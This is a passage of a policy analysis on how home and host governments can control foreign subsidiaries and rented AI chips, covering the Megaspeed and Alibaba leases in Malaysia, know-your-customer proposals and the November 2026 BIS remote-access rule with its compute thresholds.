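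Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, had the earliest delivery date. The French government requisitioned its services and ordered it to deliver its compressors to the Soviet Union. On 26 August, as Perlow describes, French police supervised the loading of the ship. That afternoon Washington barred Dresser France from any transaction involving American exports. The US commerce secretary estimated that such bans would cost Dresser France and three other European suppliers between $75 million and $600 million each over three years, and American companies about $600 million. Reagan soon narrowed the penalties to oil and gas equipment, partly to spare a struggling British supplier.

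A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the American ban, but on 17 September a district court in The Hague ordered it to do so. The case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), shows that the court considered nationality, the protective principle and effects on American territory as possible grounds for the ban and accepted none of them. The court regarded Sensor as Dutch because it was incorporated and had its seat in the Netherlands, regardless of who owned its shares.

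Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982 and announced an agreement with the Europeans on trade with the Soviet bloc. Within hours, France said it was not a party to the agreement. The dispute is good evidence that a determined host can make a subsidiary disobey its parent's government. It is weaker evidence about ownership as a ground for jurisdiction, for two reasons. Small points out that Dresser France built its compressors with technology from its American parent. And Washington's penalty was to cut off American goods and know-how, which it could have done to a company with no American shareholders.

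### Sanctions and data held abroad

The United States still applies some sanctions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Under its Cuba regulations, a company that Americans own or control is subject to US jurisdiction wherever it operates. Congress wrote a more careful rule in the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012, which prohibits foreign companies that Americans own or control from dealing with Iran. An American company counts as owning or controlling a foreign company if it holds a majority of the shares or board seats, or otherwise directs the foreign company's actions. The civil penalty falls on the American parent, so the US government can collect it at home without a foreign court's help.

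This is probably the best existing model for binding an American lab's subsidiaries. A testing law could fine the parent for any untested model that a subsidiary trained and leave the lab to work out how to keep its subsidiaries in compliance. But ownership would matter. If an Emirati partner held most of the shares and board seats in a joint venture, the US government would have to prove that the lab directed the venture.

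The CLOUD Act of 2018 similarly relies on control of data. American prosecutors had obtained a warrant in 2013 for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant could not reach them. Congress then required providers of communications and cloud services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. American courts had made similar demands in narcotics investigations in the 1980s, and Small mentions the diplomatic clashes over records they sought from the Bank of Nova Scotia.

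An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia therefore can't refuse a valid warrant just because the records are stored there. Those records could show who rented a cluster and for how long. But prosecutors can get a warrant only as part of a criminal investigation, and the act gives nobody the power to stop a training run. The act also applies to companies that serve the public, so a lab that runs its own cluster for its own research may fall outside it, though a court could still order the parent to produce its business records. A government that wanted to know about large training runs before they finished would need a separate reporting law.

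### Laws that forbid compliance

Host states have answered with blocking laws, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign orders. In 1983 the British government used an early one, the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, to stop companies from giving evidence in an American competition case, including evidence located in the United States.

The European Union's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with a list of American sanctions laws, which at first mainly targeted Cuba, Iran and Libya. Companies can recover losses that those laws cause, and can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm them. A subsidiary that an American company incorporates in Germany counts as European under the statute. American law may treat the same subsidiary as American because of its owner, so the two governments can give it opposite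 orders.

In practice, companies often fear the United States more than the EU. Telekom Deutschland cut off an Iranian bank's telephone and internet services in 2018, after the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The bank sued under the EU's blocking statute, which bars European companies from complying with the US laws it lists. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute applied even though no American official had given Telekom a specific order. But the court also told the German judges to consider whether enforcing the statute would cost Telekom too much, since its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. Neither the statute's 1996 list nor the 2018 update included chip export controls, so neither version stopped a European data-centre operator from following the rules of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

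China adopted several such laws in 2021. The commerce ministry gave itself the power to forbid Chinese companies to comply with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict their trade with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids anyone to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets them sue in Chinese courts. The Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. An American cloud company with a subsidiary in Shanghai could therefore receive a warrant at home that its Chinese staff cannot legally carry out without that approval. A Malaysian operator that cut off a Chinese tenant to satisfy the American government could in principle be sued in China, although the lawsuit would have little effect unless the operator had business or assets there.

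### What a home state can do without the host

A home state exerts most of its power over a foreign subsidiary through the parent's executives, money and technology. Pressure on executives is the quickest method, since a home government with suitable laws can punish them for refusing to stop a training run. Engineers at head office can stop the run themselves if they operate the cluster remotely. If local staff hold the passwords, the parent has to rely on its right to dismiss them, which a host court can suspend, as a French court did at Fruehauf-France.

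Financial pressure works more slowly. The parent can stop paying the subsidiary's rent and electricity bills, and the home government can fine the parent or forbid further investment. This would force a subsidiary that exists only to train its parent's models to close, but one with its own customers, or with a local investor who wants to keep the data centre running, might survive.

Both governments can order a parent to withhold new model weights, code and engineers from its subsidiary, and Washington can also use its control over the supply of AI chips. But chips already installed keep working. A denial order can threaten a subsidiary's future purchases, much as one threatened Dresser France's future business, but the compressors still went to the Soviet Union.

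A home state needs the host state's help to inspect or seize anything at a foreign subsidiary's site, or to remove a court-appointed administrator. It also depends on the host not to give the subsidiary conflicting orders. If the Emirati government requisitioned an American lab's data centre, the US government could punish the lab's local partners and stop the next shipment of chips, but the installed chips, and any model weights stored with them, would remain under Emirati control.

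## Chinese developers, cloud resellers and rented chips in Southeast Asia

A home government that wants to control a foreign subsidiary can start with the parent company's shares. But a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia may own nothing there and may be named in only one contract, signed by an affiliate in Singapore.

### Why Chinese developers rent abroad

Chinese firms rent chips abroad mainly because they can use better ones there than they can buy at home. Washington has kept Nvidia's best chips from buyers in China since 2022, and in April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Huawei makes too few chips to fill the gap.

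A Chinese firm can also build its own data centres abroad. Alibaba's cloud business opened two in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). But the headquarters test has restricted the supply of advanced chips to such sites since November 2023. Until November 2026, exporters could generally sell the same chips without a licence to a Malaysian or Singaporean company, which could then rent them to Alibaba. BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese firms therefore had a reason to find a local company to own the chips for them.

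Some leases have little to do with export controls. An app with millions of users in Jakarta responds faster from nearby servers, so its Chinese owner would want them there even if it could buy any chip at home. Being close to users helps with inference but not with training, where no users are waiting for answers, so when a Chinese lab trains a model in Johor, it usually does so for access to the chips.

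### How a lease is built

Nvidia sells chips to a server assembler, which builds them into servers and racks. A cloud operator buys the servers and installs them in a landlord's building, where it pays for space, electricity and cooling. It then rents the computing power to a developer, or to a reseller that finds the developer.

A developer's commitment to rent chips can also help finance their purchase. Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, relays the *New York Times*' account of how this worked at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Alibaba would first commit to being a customer. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money, bought Nvidia chips and put them in other companies' data centres, where Alibaba and its own customers could use them remotely. Nobody would have bought these chips without Alibaba, even though it came last in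 the chain of contracts.

Reuters has reviewed Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries. The records name a company at almost every step. The table shows what each party would ordinarily know.

| Party | Example from the Megaspeed case | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
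| Chip maker | Nvidia | Which assembler or cloud company ordered the chips | Who will rent them |
| Server assembler | Aivres, in California | The buyer and the delivery address | Whether the servers stay there |
| Landlord | YTL, in Johor | Its tenant, and how much electricity the tenant uses | Who logs in |
| Cloud operator | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | Its paying customer, the number of chips and the hours of use | The customer's own customers |
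| Reseller | Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, if it passed capacity on | Who asked for the capacity | What the software is doing |
| Developer | Alibaba, or one of its cloud customers | What it is training | Who owns the chips |

Each company in the chain usually knows its direct customer fairly well but knows little about that customer's customers. A chip maker may still know more about the eventual user than its invoices show. Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Megaspeed's future founder in 2022, according to a report in *The Information* that Stanciuc cites.

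Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, which is enough for roughly 12,000 H100s. A landlord has an advantage over everyone above it in the table because it can see from the meter how much electricity its tenant uses. Servers that are in boxes or have left the country use none. But the landlord has little reason to ask about low electricity use if the tenant pays the rent on time.

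### Leases that journalists have documented

Renting from American cloud companies involves the fewest intermediaries. *The Information* reported in 2024 that Google and Microsoft were renting Nvidia chips to Chinese customers from data centres outside China. In such a deal, one American company owns the chips, runs the cloud and bills the customer, so the US government would know which company to ask for the customer's name.

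Other arrangements are harder to trace. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held training data that would have taken too long to send over the internet. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data, trained a model there and later carried the results home. The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the data centre asked it to use a Malaysian company, so it set one up with Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as the parent. The data centre plainly knew that its customer was Chinese, but the paperwork alone would have shown a Malaysian firm.

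The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 racks with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Aivres for around $100 million. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that works on AI for finance and health. The arrangement required no smuggling, because the chips were sold to an Indonesian company and stayed in Indonesia while INF Tech used them.

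The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest AI developers, were training their newest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, in data centres owned by non-Chinese companies, and that the practice had grown since the H20 restrictions in April. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips earlier, was an exception and trained in China. Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so models that need such data have to be trained in China.

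ByteDance's plans grew much bigger in 2026. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-east Asian company, to use about 36,000 B200 chips, worth $2.5 billion, in Malaysia. The chips equal roughly 82,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as the whole Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. With all of them, ByteDance could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about six months. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese developers have also explored renting Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The gap between what they can rent and what they can buy may therefore widen.

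Almost all of this comes from journalists citing anonymous sources. The deals were at different stages when the stories appeared, so a plan for 36,000 chips is weaker evidence than 300 servers that engineers had already used. Still, several newspapers with different sources describe the same arrangement, and neither the US government nor the cloud industry disputes that Chinese firms rent chips abroad on a large scale. The dispute is about particular companies and whether some of the chips went beyond Malaysia.

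### Megaspeed's business with Alibaba

Megaspeed, which split off from the Chinese gaming group 7Road in 2023, is what people in the industry call a neocloud, a cloud company that does little except rent out AI chips. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Republican senator Cotton (2025) put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in 2024 in a letter to the US commerce secretary.

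Reuters counted 110 entries in Megaspeed's records, worth a total of $13.3 billion. That total is misleading because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping amendments to the same deals, so the hardware orders are more informative. Speedmatrix's largest orders from Aivres cover 3,450 servers with H100 chips, about 3,070 with H200s and 249 "computing modules" with GB300s, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, for about $2.5 billion. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, and the price of the modules suggests that each is a full rack of 72. On those assumptions, Speedmatrix ordered about 70,000 chips, or nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese lab renting 100,000 H100s in Johor would therefore have about as much computing power as this one company had on order.

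Much of this capacity seems to have been for Alibaba. Its subsidiary Apex agreed to pay refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, though the second entry may revise the first. Both deposits come to about $3.45 million a system, which is close to the price of the machines themselves. Speedmatrix's price for a GB300 rack was $3.2 million before extra components.

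Two other pairs of entries match. Apex had an agreement for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers. Under another agreement, listed at $1.1 billion, Apex was to receive 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by the end of February 2026. One petaflop is a million billion operations a second, and Nvidia rates a GB300 rack at 180 petaflops for 16-bit numbers. At that rating, the 249 racks that Speedmatrix ordered have a combined capacity of 44,820 petaflops.

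This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that Megaspeed bought particular machines for Alibaba rather than building up a general stock and then looking for tenants. Corporate filings also support this reading. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. It gave an Alibaba company a claim on equipment in Malaysia, and if that equipment included the advanced chips, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell them to Alibaba directly. The pledge is not suspicious by itself, because any customer that pays billions in advance would want security.

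Whether a company is a cloud provider with one huge customer or a purchasing agent for that customer matters under US law, because the 2023 rules also aimed to stop others from acquiring chips on a Chinese firm's behalf. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips in breach of US restrictions. Megaspeed says it has followed all applicable laws, including US export controls.

Reuters could not establish which deals the companies completed or who used the computing power. The best evidence of who used it comes from the *New York Times*, whose five sources said Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at YTL's data centre in Johor. Megaspeed's records, which include a seven-year agreement with YTL for 96 megawatts, fit that account. The newspaper also reported that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory in Hangzhou with ties to China's military. It was unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips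 went to the laboratory, and Alibaba called the report groundless.

### The suspected diversion

Export officials use the term "diversion" when controlled goods reach a place or user that the rules do not allow. Renting differs because a chip that a Chinese firm rents in Johor stays where its owner, the Malaysian authorities and American inspectors can find it.

Several reports suggest that some of Megaspeed's chips may have been diverted. Cotton's letter summarises a *New York Times* investigation from October 2025, which described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and a Malaysian data centre where American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes. The boxed chips were earning no rent, but the building may not have been ready for them. A year later, two people told the newspaper that smugglers had sometimes taken chips meant for such data centres into China. Bloomberg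 then reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. That report places restricted chips in China, but it doesn't show that they came from a Megaspeed order.

The documents that Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China either, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), but a company breaking the law would be unlikely to record it in a contract approval. Megaspeed's big leases are slightly better evidence in its favour, because a company that only wanted to move chips into China would not need 96 megawatts in Johor. But a company could run most of its chips honestly and still lose track of some, or sell some.

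The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, says the American investigation began in 2024, after officials noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company in person with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore has separately confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

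Nvidia's ban on sales to Megaspeed may not have been effective one step down the supply chain. In July 2025, a month after the ban began, Speedmatrix ordered $804 million of GB300 racks from Aivres. Reuters could not confirm that they were delivered. By December 2026, Nvidia was finishing its checks on Aivres and had told Reuters that it did not plan to sell to the company.

The US government waited 17 months after the inspection to blacklist the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had acted late, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, lack of information was not the main obstacle, and even a government trying to deny chips to a rival may put a trade truce first.

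After two years of investigation, BIS filed the Entity List entries on 23 November 2026, for official publication two days later. They cover seven companies: Megaspeed International, Apex and Swiftdata in Singapore; Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia; Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary; and PT Megaspeed International. BIS listed the last of these under Malaysia as well, apparently by mistake. The Malaysian trade ministry replied that the company did not operate there, and *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

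BIS will apply a presumption of denial to any application to supply the seven entities. Its stated ground, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), is a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not have to prove that any chip had reached an unauthorised user, and it did not claim to have proved this. By late November no prosecutor had announced charges against Megaspeed.

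The listing had effects within days, partly because other companies and governments acted on it. Malaysia's investment agency told data centres not to host or serve the listed firms. DayOne, which hopes to sell shares in the United States, began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending Speedmatrix's lease, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). BIS had not ordered anyone to switch off chips, but a landlord can do so by cutting off a tenant's power.

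Nobody has explained what will happen to the chips. If Speedmatrix fails to supply the promised computing power, Apex may be able to claim the equipment under its pledge. But Apex is on the Entity List too, so transferring restricted chips to it would require a licence, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. The chips could end up idle in Johor while the two companies argue over them. Washington would be better off with the chips idle than in use, provided that someone keeps monitoring them.

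### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where a bank must find out who owns a customer before opening an account. Under such a rule, a cloud provider would have to check that a customer like the Malaysian company in the suitcase case was what it appeared to be, and look for the owner behind the offshore holding company.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the people who owned those customers, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The American companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but never issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order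 behind the part on AI training.

The proposal would have helped with Google and Microsoft, but much less with Megaspeed, which was neither American nor a reseller of an American company's cloud service. Speedmatrix bought its own servers. A cloud rule based on the provider's nationality leaves out the neoclouds, where much of the Chinese demand went.

The November 2026 rule avoids this problem because it applies to the chips themselves. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and the other restricted countries must identify their end users, whoever owns the data centres. An operator also cannot stay under the licence threshold by dividing one customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share their work over a network, as Morrison Foerster explains. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that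 bought chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese lab may then need a licence.

A cloud provider can check a customer's name more easily than it can find out what the customer is computing. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and colleagues, examines what a provider could learn about the work without reading the customer's data or code. The provider's billing records already put an upper limit on the FLOP of any training run. The provider may also be able to tell training from inference, because in a training run thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could use such signs to spot a very large training run and keep records of it for a government.

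Heim and colleagues were less hopeful that providers could report the details of a customer's work. A provider cannot easily tell what data a model learned from or what the finished model can do, and customers have commercial reasons to hide both. A customer can also hide the size of a training run by splitting it between unrelated providers. Relying on providers also assumes that they are on the government's side. Megaspeed's biggest customer had paid it billions in deposits. A company in that position could keep every record Heim and colleagues wanted and still be a poor source, because it might lose the customer if it told the truth about them. A check by the data centre's landlord or the server assembler would be cruder but harder for the customer to influence, since neither depends on one developer for its business.

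### What Beijing can see of a run abroad

China's government has no inspectors in Johor, and neither Speedmatrix nor YTL answers to it, so its best source is the developer. Alibaba is based in Hangzhou, and officials could ask it for Apex's contracts. Officials worried about a run of 10^27 FLOP could use the contract for 44,820 petaflops to work out how long Alibaba would have to rent the capacity to finish one. It would take almost eleven months, assuming the rated speed doubles for 8-bit numbers and the machines achieve 40% of it.

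Officials would find it much harder to check the answer, because the cloud operator keeps the records of which jobs ran, and when, in Malaysia. If Alibaba told Beijing that it had used the machines only to answer customers' questions, Beijing would need those records, or Malaysia's help, to disprove it. And if Alibaba had in turn rented the machines to other Chinese firms, it might not know what they had trained.

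Computing abroad also leaves traces inside China. Money leaving the country normally goes through a bank that answers to Chinese regulators, so they could notice a $2 billion payment to a cloud company in Singapore. But a group with foreign earnings can pay from an account abroad. Engineers in China who control a distant cluster need a network connection, which is visible even if its contents are encrypted. Customs officers could have opened the suitcases in March 2025, but the 60 hard drives of training data inside would not have been an obvious sign of computing abroad unless someone had told the officers what to look for.

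Small firms are more of a problem for the Chinese government than Alibaba is. The government already knows that Alibaba and ByteDance train large models, and newspapers have reported where. It may not know that a start-up has a Malaysian company with local directors and 300 servers. The start-up could not train the largest models on those servers. By the time it can afford enough servers to do so, it will probably be well known in China, though it might also have moved its head office to Singapore.

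By the time a company releases a model, it is too late to regulate the training, but Beijing could still use its security assessments of public chatbots to make the company disclose where it trained the model and on how many chips. The assessments would miss models that a company kept for its own use or offered only abroad.

Washington may soon know more than Beijing about the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad. A data centre that wants an American licence to keep its large Chinese tenants is unlikely to get one without disclosing their names and the size of their leases. If operators apply, BIS will have a list of Chinese developers' biggest foreign clusters, collected in order to deny those developers chips. Beijing could compile the same list without any host's consent by ordering Chinese firms to report every large lease abroad, including those held by affiliates. The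 firms would have some reason to comply, since American records or another leak to a newspaper could expose a false report.

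## When renting a chip counts as exporting it

American export law governs the movement of goods, software and technology. When Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou log in to a cluster in Johor, the chips stay in Johor. The engineers send data over the network and receive a trained model some weeks later. The US government could forbid Nvidia to ship the same chips to Hangzhou, but for nearly 18 years BIS held that letting engineers there use them remotely was not an export.

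### Why BIS treated renting as a service

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. It took much the same view of software. An American company could keep a controlled program on its own server and let foreigners run it, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

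For most goods, it makes sense for export controls to depend on possession, because a missile part is of little use to someone who can't get hold of it. But a developer that rents 10,000 AI chips for six months can train the same model as one that owns them. Possession still matters because an owner can also resell the chips, take them apart or hand them to the army.

A bill in Congress would address this by letting BIS regulate access to chips directly. In November 2026, without waiting for the bill, the administration made a customer's access to chips a reason to control their shipment.

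### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but that bill lapsed without becoming law. The current bill will lapse too unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It would not ban anything by itself. BIS would still have to decide which customers to restrict, on which chips and above what amount. "Foreign persons" is a very wide category that includes, for example, a German university renting a few H100s in Ohio, and nobody in Washington seems to want to require a licence in that case.

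The bill could make the most difference inside the United States. A chip that goes from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the country, so there is no export for BIS to attach a condition to. The November rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. As worded, it does not apply to a data centre in Virginia, even if all its tenants are Chinese. Nanos and colleagues made a similar point about Chinese companies that build data centres in America and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer that loses its chips in Johor might therefore find it legally easier to rent American chips in America.

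### How section 744.24 works

The November rule is an interim final rule, so BIS put it into force at once, on 19 November 2026, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule's main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, is an end-use control, which means that whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. The United States has long had such controls on items for foreign missile and nuclear programmes. Section 744.24 adds a new end use, which is supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. Renting out a chip is still not an export in itself, but it is now a reason to require a licence for the shipment that makes the rental possible.

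The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, already required companies applying to sell H200-class chips to China to list the remote users and screen who could log in. That condition covered only sales that needed a licence anyway, whereas Section 744.24 requires a licence because of the remote user.

Suppose an operator in Japan orders 5,000 H100s from a server assembler in Taiwan and plans to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba. The assembler needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the plan when it ships, which, as under the headquarters test, includes being aware that such a plan is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires suppliers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect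 ownership or control from China. Using a reseller would not help, because the control also covers indirect access. Nor could the assembler rely on the usual exception to US export controls for foreign products with a small enough share of American content, because Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers cannot use it when they know of a prohibited use.

The licence requirement seems to cover all 5,000 chips, not just Alibaba's 1,000, because it applies to advanced chips for any data centre that supplies Chinese firms above the threshold. The operator would therefore have a strong reason to put its Chinese tenants in a separate building. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers apart from others. BIS will judge applications case by case and has not stated a presumption of refusal.

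The rule is less clear about how the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP applies when a data centre has several Chinese tenants. One passage of its introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China, and another refers to "companies". If BIS adds the tenants' computing power together, ten start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold. If BIS counts each tenant separately, the data centre could host dozens of Chinese tenants with 700 H100s each without needing a licence. Adding them together better fits the word "aggregate" and the rule's purpose, but operators would be wise to ask BIS.

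BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which works better against training than against inference. To collect 100,000 H100s without any one site going over the threshold, a developer would need 132 separate data centres. Training a model across them would require constant traffic between the sites, which would make them look linked. A chatbot can run as many independent copies, each on one or two servers, so a Chinese company could spread the copies over dozens of small, unrelated providers whose only connection would be that they had the same customer.

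The rule covers later changes of use through the term "in-country transfer", which in export law includes a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. If the Japanese operator stopped renting its chips to a local bank and rented them to Alibaba instead, it would need a licence, and so would a company making the same switch with chips it had bought second-hand. Renting comes closest to counting as exporting here, because a lease can create a licence requirement even though nobody ships anything.

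Data centres that supplied Chinese firms above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand or to replace its chips every few years. An operator that already has all the chips it wants and a Chinese tenant on a seven-year lease might be tempted to ignore it. But even that operator has reason to comply, because Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary lost its landlord within days of being blacklisted.

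Commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video in an app or the next product in an online shop, are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption helps ByteDance and the big Chinese online retailers considerably, but the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. ByteDance could truthfully describe a cluster as a recommender system when it signs the lease and change its use later. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its tenant's software is doing, which Heim and colleagues thought would be the hardest thing for a cloud provider to learn.

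The rule is stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Any shipment of advanced chips to these countries now needs a licence, whoever the tenants are, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. If the operator in the example were in Johor, the assembler would need a licence even if every tenant were a Malaysian bank.

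Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt from this country requirement if the exporter files the monthly reports. But the exemption does not seem to extend to section 744.24. A supplier could ship chips to an American cloud company in Johor without a licence, but would need one if it knew that the company was going to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba.

### The threshold in numbers

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,831, so it takes about 758 of them to reach the threshold of 12 million. That is 94 of the usual eight-chip servers plus six more chips. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. About 333 B200s reach the threshold, fewer than would fill five of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells its newer Blackwell chips.

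TPP is speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Dividing 12 million by 8 therefore shows that a cluster at the threshold can perform 1.5 million trillion (1.5 × 10^18) 8-bit operations a second, whatever chips it uses. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the rated speed, so in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) the cluster would perform about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, which many developers still use for much of their training, the total would be half that, or 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

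The table applies the same arithmetic, at 40% of 8-bit speed, to leases that journalists and researchers have described. It assumes that each server in the suitcase example held eight H100s, and it counts INF Tech's Blackwell chips as B200s.

| Customer | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant exactly at the threshold | 758 H100s or 333 B200s | 12 million | 1 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
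| Unnamed company with the suitcases, Malaysia | 2,400 H100s | 38 million | 3 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 B200s | 83 million | 7 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

All four leases exceed the threshold, including the one whose training data fitted into four suitcases. ByteDance's planned cluster could do a training run the size of Grok 4's, around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in three months, while a tenant with a lease exactly at the threshold would need 26 years.

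The threshold is also low compared with earlier American rules. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Faegre Drinker (2025) describes. A cluster of 758 H100s would take over five years to perform that many.

A tenant below the threshold can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's computing speed but slower connections between chips. With 758 of those chips, training would have taken about five months. V3 was close to the best open models of its day but is well behind the best ones now. A start-up that rents just under the limit could therefore build a respectable model for finance or health, though it would have no chips to spare for the failed experiments that usually come before a successful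 run.

The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time. As the largest training runs grow, 12 million TPP becomes a smaller fraction of what a leading lab needs, which makes the rule stricter. Better training methods make it less strict, because they let a developer train a more capable model on the same 758 chips.

### Is the rule lawful?

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. Critics can cite the Remote Access Security Act as evidence against the rule. Latham & Watkins reports that the bill passed the House partly because many saw a gap in BIS's authority. Members would have had less reason to vote for a new power if they thought BIS already had it.

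The best reply is that the November rule regulates the sale of chips to buyers who plan a particular use for them, rather than access to the chips. BIS has regulated sales of other goods this way for decades. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* similarly describes the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud computing without overturning it.

This reply is convincing for new shipments. It is weaker for changes of use, because an operator that replaces a bank with Alibaba as a customer is still using its chips to run a data centre, and a court might doubt that a new customer is a new end use. It does not work for the 90-day deadline, which applies even if nobody ships or transfers anything. BIS may have seen this problem, since its only penalty for missing the deadline is a restriction on future exports, which it could impose anyway.

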